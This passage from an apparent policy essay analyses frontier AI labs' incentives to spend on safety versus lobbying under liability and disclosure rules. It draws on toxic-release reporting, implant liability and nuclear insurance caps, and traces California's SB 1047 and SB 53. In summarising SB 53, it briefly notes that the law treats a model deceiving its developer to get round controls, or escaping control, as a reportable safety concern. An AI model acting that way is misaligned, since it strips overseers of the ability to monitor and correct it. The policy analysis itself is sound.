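- Direct safety regulation avoids the problem of limited assets, but it is only as good as the regulator's knowledge.

A proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. This would raise the industry's stake in safety and give each lab a reason to watch the others. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead recommends a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the American law for nuclear accidents. A backstop would help victims get paid,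 but it wouldn't raise K unless labs paid for it according to their risk. CSIS also recommends licensed organisations to verify companies' safety, which could help insurers tell careful labs from careless ones.

### Lobbying for a shield that everyone gets

A liability shield usually protects every company in the industry, including those that didn't pay to lobby for it, so each lab would prefer that the others do the lobbying.

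Suppose four identical labs each face K = 100, and the share of harm that each must pay depends on their combined influence spending. Each lab weighs another dollar of influence spending against only its own saving. The four together therefore spend $16.7 million on influence, the same as one lab would spend alone, and each still spends $9.2 million on safety. If one lab had more at stake than the rest, it would pay for all the influence spending.

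The outcome changes if the labs form a trade association that makes each one pay its share. Because the association counts the savings of all four labs, it raises influence spending to $58.2 million, or $14.6 million per lab. Each lab then has to pay for only 18 percent of the harm it causes, so safety work is no longer worth the money and spending on it falls from $9.2 million to zero.

In this model, then, the public benefits when labs free-ride on each other's lobbying, so anything that helps them campaign together harms the public. If this is right, we should expect labs to pay individually for narrow exemptions that suit only themselves, and to seek broad shields through associations or shared campaign funds. Joint liability could have the side effect of giving all the labs the same reason to campaign against it.

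Labs can also free-ride on each other's safety research. LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that a company bears the full cost of this research while its competitors capture much of the benefit. These spillovers reduce what a lab will spend on safety, but each dollar it does spend may also make other companies' models safer.

### Chips that could be training the next model

The lab's options so far have not included capability work, which probably competes most directly with safety work. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a company that skips safety precautions develops its systems faster and usually reaches the market first.

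The model can include this by raising the price of safety. Suppose that the chips and researchers needed for a dollar of safety work would have earned $1.50 in capability work. Each dollar of safety work then costs the lab $1.50, while a dollar of influence, which needs hardly any chips, still costs $1. With K = 100, safety spending falls from $9.2 million to $2.3 million, and influence spending rises from $16.7 million to $21.0 million. If the same chips and researchers would have earned about $1.77 or more, the lab does no safety work.

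A faster race therefore produces less safety and more lobbying even if the law doesn't change. More capable models may also cause more harm, which would raise K and increase spending on both, so the net effect on safety could be positive or negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for competing tasks. They also find that employers should restrict outside activities most tightly when performance on the job is hard to measure. For AI, this is an argument for rules that act directly on capability work. For instance, a compulsory testing period before release would reduce what a lab gains by moving chips from safety to capability work.

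### Weak rules that land on someone else

A lab can also escape a safety rule by leaving safety work to its customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a game with a regulator and two companies. The generalist builds a general-purpose model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies agree how to split the revenue, the generalist invests in safety, and the specialist then adds to it. If either company walks away, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

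The main numerical example starts with no rule and an equal split of revenue between the companies. The generalist brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.50, and each earns 3/16, or about 0.19. If the regulator then sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone, safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the product already met the requirement.

The rule makes the specialist do any safety work the generalist skips, which would otherwise be missing from the final product. Under the formulas of Laufer and colleagues, the generalist stops investing if the equal split stays in place, and the specialist does all the work for almost no profit. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe in this case, by up to a quarter. If the companies instead choose the split that maximises their combined earnings, the generalist invests almost as much as it did without the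 rule (0.245 instead of 0.25), but it takes 88 percent of the revenue and leaves the specialist with no profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share the revenue, whatever the split, at least one weak rule of this kind backfires. They also solve nearly 50,000 versions of a richer game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules still backfired there when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist.

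Stronger rules on both companies, with minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, double safety to 1 and raise each company's earnings from 3/16 to 1/4. The companies couldn't have achieved this with a simple promise. Once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, and the generalist would end up worse off than with no deal. The rules act as a commitment device by holding each company to a bargain that both prefer, so companies could have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

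The backfiring result may not hold in a more realistic market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that serves several competing companies and bargains with each over fees. In that model, minimum safety levels raise investment whether they apply to the provider or to its customers, although strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. Laufer and colleagues' game is also a poor guide to catastrophes because it assumes that buyers pay for every improvement in safety.

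Neither paper includes lobbying, but the earnings in the backfiring example suggest what a generalist would lobby for. When the companies choose the split that maximises their combined earnings, the generalist earns about 0.37 under the weak rule on the specialist, roughly twice what it earns with no rule, and 0.25 under the strong rules on both companies. A lab in that position would welcome regulation but lobby for the weak rule, which makes the product less safe.

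## Earlier industries: toxic-release reporting, medical implants and nuclear power

American lawmakers tried disclosure, liability and limits on liability in other industries long before anyone proposed them for AI. Factories have had to report their toxic releases to the public since the late 1980s. In the 1990s injured patients sued the companies that sold raw materials to implant makers, until Congress exempted those suppliers. Since 1957 the law has capped what owners of nuclear reactors pay for an accident. Economists have studied how companies responded to each rule, but there is much less evidence on nuclear safety than on factories and implants.

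### What factories had to publish

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after disasters such as the gas leak in Bhopal, India. The law required manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees to report how much they released of each listed substance that they made or used above a threshold amount. The list grew from about 300 substances to more than 600 by 1995. The law set no limit on releases. According to Bui and Mayer's *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, its premise was that informed communities would pressure polluters.

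In 1988, 19,762 plants reported releasing a total of 4.57 billion pounds of toxic chemicals, according to an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) press release, *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990). By 2001, reported releases had fallen by about 54.5 percent (EPA, 2003). The decline has continued more slowly, with releases falling 21 percent from 2013 to 2022, according to the EPA's *Toxic chemical releases have declined 21% in 10 years* (2024). These totals are in pounds, so a pound of arsenic counts the same as a pound of acetone.

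### How investors and neighbours reacted

A disclosure rule that sets no limits changes companies' behavior only if somebody reacts to the figures. Investors seemed to react at once. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when toxic-release data were first published in June 1989, the share prices of reporting companies fell relative to what the overall market movement would predict.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found a flaw in this kind of study. Every company's figures came out on the same day, but the usual statistical test treats each company's share price as separate evidence. If other bad news hit polluting industries that day, the test would count its effect many times. When Bui corrected for this, oil companies showed no significant reaction, and companies that reported releases did about as well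 as companies that didn't. Bui applied the correction only to the oil industry, so investors may still have punished polluters in other industries.

Neighbours reacted less than the law's supporters had hoped. Bui and Mayer tracked house prices in Massachusetts ZIP codes from 1987 to 1992, using repeat sales of the same houses. Neither the first release figures nor the later declines in releases had a detectable effect on prices. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a price gain of more than half a percent from even a large fall in releases. Prices didn't respond even where many people read newspapers, and releases fell no faster where residents were better placed to organise against a polluter. Sanders, by contrast, finds that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory added more data.

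Even when house prices do fall, the factory's owners may not mind. Bui and Mayer point out that cheaper land nearby could help them if they want to expand.

### Cleaner plants or cleaner reports

Nobody in the United States tracked toxic releases before 1987, so researchers can't compare plants' releases before and after the reporting rule. Bui instead linked oil refineries' reports to confidential census data on each plant. Refineries had become much cleaner, but not by switching to unlisted substances or making different products.

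But disclosure was probably not the main reason. Toxic air releases rose and fell with ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which the EPA already controlled through binding rules. Releases were lower when refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants. They were also much lower, relative to the size of the operation, in states that had added their own toxics rules, such as statewide reduction goals. Bui concludes that disclosure most likely worked by giving state and local governments figures they could use to regulate. States that set such goals may differ in other ways, but Bui's explanation fits the evidence better than pressure from investors or neighbours.

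The reports are a weak measure of pollution. Plants estimate their own releases, and Bui notes that the EPA's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. Some companies reported totals smaller than the sum of the figures that made them up. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors, which did not always show the large drops that plants had reported.

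De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many kinds of real measurements, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Invented or carelessly rounded numbers often break this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow it, which suggests plants were not estimating those releases accurately. Neither test is conclusive for a single plant, partly because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other factories.

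Self-reported figures can also make a plant look worse than it is. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland that turned out not to exist. The EPA now compares the inventory with other filings, such as plants' reports under their water permits, and contacts plants whose figures differ widely.

The national decline therefore reflects both real cuts, many of them due to other rules, and changes in how plants estimated their releases. None of these studies can show how large each part was. The worked model of a lab had the same weakness, because a company could raise its published score more cheaply by writing than by doing safety work.

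The inventory survived lobbying, however. Companies have little reason to fight a rule that is cheap to follow. By 2004, Bui reports, some 35 states had passed broader right-to-know laws of their own.

### When liability encourages research

Liability can increase or reduce research, because a company that expects lawsuits can either design a safer product or drop it. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared what large American firms paid for liability insurance in the 1980s with how much research they did. At average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15 percent. At very high costs, it reduced research. The link was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect when courts hold companies responsible for bad designs.

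Companies that launch many new products might both do more research and pay more for insurance, so this comparison doesn't establish cause. Later research used changes in the law to get better evidence of cause. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) describe their earlier finding that patents for medical devices fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for equipment that prevents injuries, and manufacturers seem to have responded to that demand.

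Patents and research budgets don't measure safety. Galasso and Luo's later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, comes closer by examining lawsuits over medical devices. Companies introduced fewer new products in the types of device that attracted lawsuits, but they did not patent less, and the devices they developed appear to have been safer. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be fewer or later releases of better-tested models. Whether that is a loss depends on how much harm the testing prevents.

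### Five cents' worth of polymer

Implants show what happens when liability falls on a company that can do little about the danger. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its implant in 1983, and surgeons liked it. Several years later the implants began to break up inside patients, and many lawsuits drove Vitek into bankruptcy in June 1990.

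The patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek the polymer. Galasso and Luo count 651 suits by 1,605 patients and spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars in total from these sales. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $25,000 for each person who sued. At the same time, patients with silicone breast implants were suing silicone suppliers.

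DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the rest required buyers to promise to cover the supplier's legal costs and to prove they had enough insurance to do so.

A small model by Galasso and Luo explains why suppliers left instead of charging more. A supplier sells the same material to implant makers and to a much larger market, such as car makers. If the price to implant makers is p, they buy 1 − p units. Each unit sold to them exposes the supplier to an expected loss l from lawsuits. With production costs of zero, the supplier's profit from implants is

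(p − l)(1 − p)

and the best price is (1 + l)/2. With no lawsuits, the supplier charges 0.50, sells 0.50 units and earns 0.25. If l is 0.5, it charges 0.75, sells half as much and earns about 0.06. Once l reaches 1, there is no price at which implants are worth supplying. The supplier leaves, and because its other market is so much larger, it loses almost nothing.

To measure the damage, Galasso and Luo searched the text of American medical device patents for terms such as "implant" and "prosthesis". They compared patenting from 1985 to 1995 in technical categories made up mostly of implant patents with patenting in other medical device categories. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have discouraged inventors. After 1990, patenting of implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. Before then, the two groups had followed similar trends, and the gap widened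 as more suppliers left.

Further checks support the explanation. American firms' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. FDA approvals of new implants also fell. Polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont, as the model predicts for a supplier with large markets outside implants.

### Repair or rent-seeking?

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implants. On paper, this is the kind of liability shield that Baumol's argument gives reason to distrust. Large companies gained from it, and medical device makers had campaigned for relief. Their trade association commissioned a report on the shortage of implant materials, and one of its senior executives testified at a Senate hearing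 in 1994.

The evidence still favours calling the exemption a repair. DuPont could not have made Vitek's joint safer without taking over its design, so making the company pay did almost nothing for safety. The exemption left liability with the implant makers, who chose the materials and tested the devices. Implant patenting also recovered, relative to other devices, four to five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo present this only as an illustration, since other things could have caused the recovery over so long a period.

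Exempting suppliers leaves injured patients with nobody to collect from when a manufacturer goes bankrupt, as Vitek did. Suppliers also knew something about the risks, since DuPont sometimes sent implant makers references to research on adverse reactions. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients and others at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract any harm that those devices might have done.

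Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because large suppliers of general-purpose inputs serve many small start-ups that might go bankrupt. A frontier developer that sells access to its model resembles DuPont in this respect, but the reason for exempting DuPont applies less well to it. A lab designs the model, tests it for dangerous abilities and can often see how customers use it. It could reduce many of the harms itself, which DuPont mostly could not, so exempting it would remove an incentive to do so. The argument for an exemption is stronger for a company that supplies a lab with electricity or office software.

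### How the nuclear industry won its cap

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped the industry's liability at the total, $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the law's two aims as making sure that victims could be paid and removing the threat of enormous claims that kept companies out.

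In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money for nuclear accidents with the industry's. If an accident costs more than the reactor's own insurance covers, the owners of every large reactor in the country now owe a share of the excess. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, this pool and the private insurance together exceeded $560 million, and the government's obligation for large reactors effectively ended.

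The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current terms. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. Beyond that, each of 95 reactors owes up to $158 million per accident, in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year. With a possible 5 percent surcharge, the cap on total liability is about $16.3 billion. In return, owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which makes it easier for victims to collect.

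The Act was supposed to last ten years. Congress has extended it five times, most recently in 2024, by 40 years to the end of 2065. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (2002), accepts that protecting an infant industry was a coherent argument in the 1950s but thinks that argument had long since stopped applying. During the renewal debate at the time, Vice President Dick Cheney said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants without the Act. Heyes replies that this may be true but doesn't justify a subsidy, because one could say the same of any activity that loses money.

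Heyes also infers from the industry's lobbying that it considers the subsidy large. The lobbying is weaker evidence than it seems, since a cap can matter to nervous investors even if the expected payments above it are small. Over the decades Congress also shifted the cost from taxpayers to reactor owners and raised the cap almost thirtyfold in cash terms, which doesn't look like simple capture. The need for renewal gave Congress regular chances to make these changes, and a 40-year extension removes most of those chances.

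Under the new terms, reactors below 100 megawatts don't pay into the pool. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, which would need a single insurance policy of at most $74 million. Taxpayers would cover damage above that, up to the old limit of $560 million.

### What the cap is worth

A liability cap is a subsidy because it spares the reactor owner the cost of insurance against the largest accidents. Estimating its value requires knowing how likely those accidents are. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, based their calculation on what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and an official estimate of the worst case. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. In a comment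 on that article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and that the subsidy figures were four to ten times too high.

Heyes later warned readers against relying on either estimate, including his own. The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a catastrophe and price policies accordingly, and he thought they did not.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead used engineering studies of accidents at particular plants. It estimated about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. It explains this figure with an accident that costs $500 billion and happens about three times in 100 million years. Those numbers multiply to only $15,000 a year, so they can't be the whole calculation. The office cautioned against treating the estimate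 as precise.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a 1981 study that used premiums to infer how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core. It came to about once every 400 years of operation per reactor, while a leading government report had estimated once every 20,000. A 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth than the government's. The paper takes this as a sign that insurers can price rare disasters, at least up to the limits of their policies.

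### What keeps reactors safe

No American nuclear accident has led to public claims that exceeded the first layer of insurance. The worst, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments and legal costs. The Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 caused more than $200 billion in damage, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion.

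The liability rules can explain only a little of the American record. The pool charges every reactor the same amount, whichever one caused the accident. If a reactor caused $10 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay $500 million and each of the 95 reactors would owe $100 million. An owner with a single reactor would therefore pay about 1 percent of the damage above the insured amount, however careless the owner had been.

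Owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident destroys an expensive plant, and cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, compared with the $42 million that insurers paid out on claims, not counting legal costs. The NRC must license every reactor and can impose new requirements, as it did after Fukushima. Heyes argues that capping liability leaves the regulator to do most of the work of preventing a catastrophe. He doubts that regulators can do it alone, and cites testimony in a Canadian court case that the utility Ontario Hydro kept some discretion over safety even under regulation, and took the cost of safety into account.

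Inspections by insurers and by other utilities fill part of the gap. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that covers the reactors, inspects each site and charges a higher premium where it finds problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the insurer's ratings agree fairly well with the NRC's findings and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The utilities founded that institute after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants.

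The shared pool gives them a financial reason to do so, since one owner's mistake could cost all the others $158 million per reactor. But the pool had existed for four years before the accident, and the institute started only because of the accident. Fear of what another meltdown would do to the whole industry may have mattered more than the potential payments.

### Using these rules for AI

Disclosure appears to have reduced toxic releases mainly where state governments used the figures to set goals. Where plants estimated their own releases and hardly anyone checked, the reports were of doubtful accuracy. A state that requires AI companies to publish safety plans should therefore expect little from publication alone. It would also need an agency able to act on the plans and some independent measurements to compare with the companies' reports.

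That measurement will be harder to make for AI. An inspector can measure the lead in the air beside a factory, but nothing comparable measures how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. Published safety plans also contain no quantity that should fall each year. Incident reports come closer to providing one, but companies will disagree about what to count. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts similar disputes over which events qualify as an "AI incident" if AI companies adopt insurance arrangements like the nuclear industry's.

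For liability, the implant cases suggest asking who can prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Suing a company that can't prevent it mostly drives the company out of the market. A company that can prevent it can respond by making the product safer, withdrawing it, or lobbying for an exemption. A legislature can judge an exemption request partly by whether anyone still liable could do the safety work instead.

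*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The parallel also depends on copying the whole nuclear arrangement, which combined a cap on liability with compulsory insurance, a waiver of legal defences and a regulator that could refuse a licence. An AI company that obtained only the cap would be protected from claims above it without the obligations that made this protection tolerable in the nuclear industry.

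The small number of labs makes a shared pool difficult. Six labs would have to promise $2.5 billion each to match the $15 billion that the owners of 95 reactors promise. The labs might also all lose value at once after a major accident, just when the money was due. But each lab would have much more to lose from a rival's carelessness than a reactor owner does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, recommends requiring the leading developers to buy cover for specified catastrophes from one specialised insurer, preferably one that they own jointly. It also recommends barring developers from meeting the requirement through an insurer that they own alone.

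Such an insurer would have to foresee the danger to price it. The same article finds that life insurers, who had planned for epidemics, coped well with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Reactor insurers know roughly what a meltdown looks like, but an AI insurer would have to cover harm from abilities that the next model might turn out to have.

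All the older rules also worked slowly. The EPA published the first toxic-release figures, for 1987, in June 1989. Congress exempted implant suppliers eight years after Vitek's bankruptcy, and patenting took several more years to recover. Nuclear inspectors can return to the same reactor for decades, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. An AI inspector would therefore learn more from how a company tests and releases its models than from studying any one model in detail.

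## California: from a vetoed liability bill to the SB 53 disclosure law

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have tied safety duties for frontier developers to liability for the harm their models caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a less demanding law that mostly requires developers to publish and report information. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and OpenAI and Anthropic took positions on both, so we can compare how the same companies responded as the requirements became less demanding.

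### How SB 1047 joined safety to liability

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for dangers. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Every year an outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a senior executive would have signed a statement assessing the remaining risks.

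The state's attorney general could have sued for damages and penalties if a developer broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those penalties would be up to $100 million and $300 million. A developer could not have passed this liability on to customers by contract.

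A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similar models. In the worked model, safety work benefits a lab only by making accidents less likely. Under SB 1047, a careful lab would also have been less likely to have to pay if an accident happened anyway. The comparison with rivals would have discouraged any one lab from falling behind, though it might have let the whole industry settle on a low standard. Courts can also compare documents more easily than practices, so without the audits the bill might have rewarded labs for how well they wrote their protocols.

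### What the labs wanted instead

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that dangers such as biological weapons are national security matters for the federal government, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon objected to giving state agencies responsibility for such dangers, but not to any particular safety duty. He also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they covered a federal AI safety institute, computing resources for researchers, and AI education, and none would have made labs liable.

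Meta opposed the bill too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Meta's state policy manager told the newspaper's editorial board that the company was worried about open-source innovation. Meta let other developers download and build on its Llama models. SB 1047 covered many modified copies as well as the originals, so Meta probably had more to fear from it than a company that kept its models on its own servers.

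In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. Under its proposal, companies would write their own safety plans, and until something went wrong the state would mainly check that they published the plans and told the truth about them. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had set the catastrophe off. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal. It argued that courts rightly wouldn't blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the maker can't prevent it, but that an AI developer can train a model to refuse. By that reasoning, DuPont is like the laptop maker because it can't prevent people from misusing its products.

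Anthropic's plan relied almost entirely on the threat of liability, which Shavell's analysis suggests is weakest for the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed. Anthropic objected to rules that apply before harm occurs, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a new agency might order useless ones. It pointed out that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy the first time it applied the policy to a product.

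Legislators accepted some of the changes, dropping a planned Frontier Model Division, removing a perjury penalty and changing the legal standard that developers had to meet. Russell Wald, of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, said the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and appeased a couple of leading companies. In August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It did not ask him to sign the bill.

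In the same letter, Anthropic warned that under a law requiring only transparency, a company could declare very weak safety practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". Thirteen months later, it endorsed SB 53, which comes close to being such a law.

### The veto and the second bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and called for rules based on more evidence. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener drew on their recommendations for SB 53.

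SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues, so the complaint about size does not explain why Newsom signed it. Business groups noticed this and quoted the governor's own experts, who had advised against thresholds based on developer size. The experts' support for transparency gave Newsom some of the evidence he had asked for in his veto message, but the much lower cost to companies probably also mattered.

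SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million
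- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- let companies keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view
- removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

The registered opponents in the committee's analysis were business groups such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and none was a frontier developer. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted further changes, and complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". This pattern fits the worked model, which suggested that labs would seek broad relief through associations. But it is weak evidence, because the analysis doesn't show what any lab told an association to ask for.

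In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Governor Newsom in a letter to let companies comply with state law by following federal or international frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). In a public post, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The final law grants a small part of Lehane's request. The state may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

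Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after legislators amended it, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. The law gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for a year earlier:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | Partly | Yes |
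| Create no new AI regulator | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | No | Yes |
| Leave contractors out of whistleblower protection | No | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | No | Yes |
| Make the quality of the plan count in deciding liability | Yes | No |

SB 53 met every request in the table except the one that would have cost Anthropic money after a disaster. Anthropic may have had little to do with this outcome, since business groups also wanted a lighter law. But it shows that a company can ask for less supervision in return for more liability and get only the reduced supervision.

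### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to these definitions every year. According to the committee's analysis, they may need updating because developers may be able to build a dangerous model with less computing as training becomes more efficient.

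Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help make weapons of mass destruction, that commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or that escape control. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased models. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, but a company must follow its own framework and must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

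Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that leading labs already publish with a new model, can serve as this report.

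Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone has been injured or a catastrophe has happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The reports are confidential, but the office will publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

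The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and a monthly update on what the company has done in response.

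Only the attorney general can sue over the reporting and publication rules, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in that group, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. In the worked model, an expected liability this small led to neither safety work nor influence effort.

SB 53 holds each developer to a safety plan that the developer writes itself, so one that commits to little faces little risk of penalty. Under SB 1047, a weak plan would have counted against the developer in court. SB 53 does discourage companies from lying about their plans, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

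### OpenAI's subpoenas

During the campaign over SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed several advocacy groups, including Encode, which sponsored the bill, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group that supported it. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its court fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop OpenAI's change from nonprofit control to a more conventional company.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics while legislators were still debating SB 53, and denied that Musk funded Encode. Kwon replied that Encode had joined the case in support of Musk, and that OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing who was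 funding and working with such groups.

Encode's part in the case gives OpenAI an ordinary legal reason to ask about funding, but a weaker reason to ask for messages to legislators. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena costs a small nonprofit far more, relative to its budget, than sending one costs a large lab. Baumol's worry about litigation as a business tool therefore applies to its use against political opponents as well as competitors.

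### What changed at the labs

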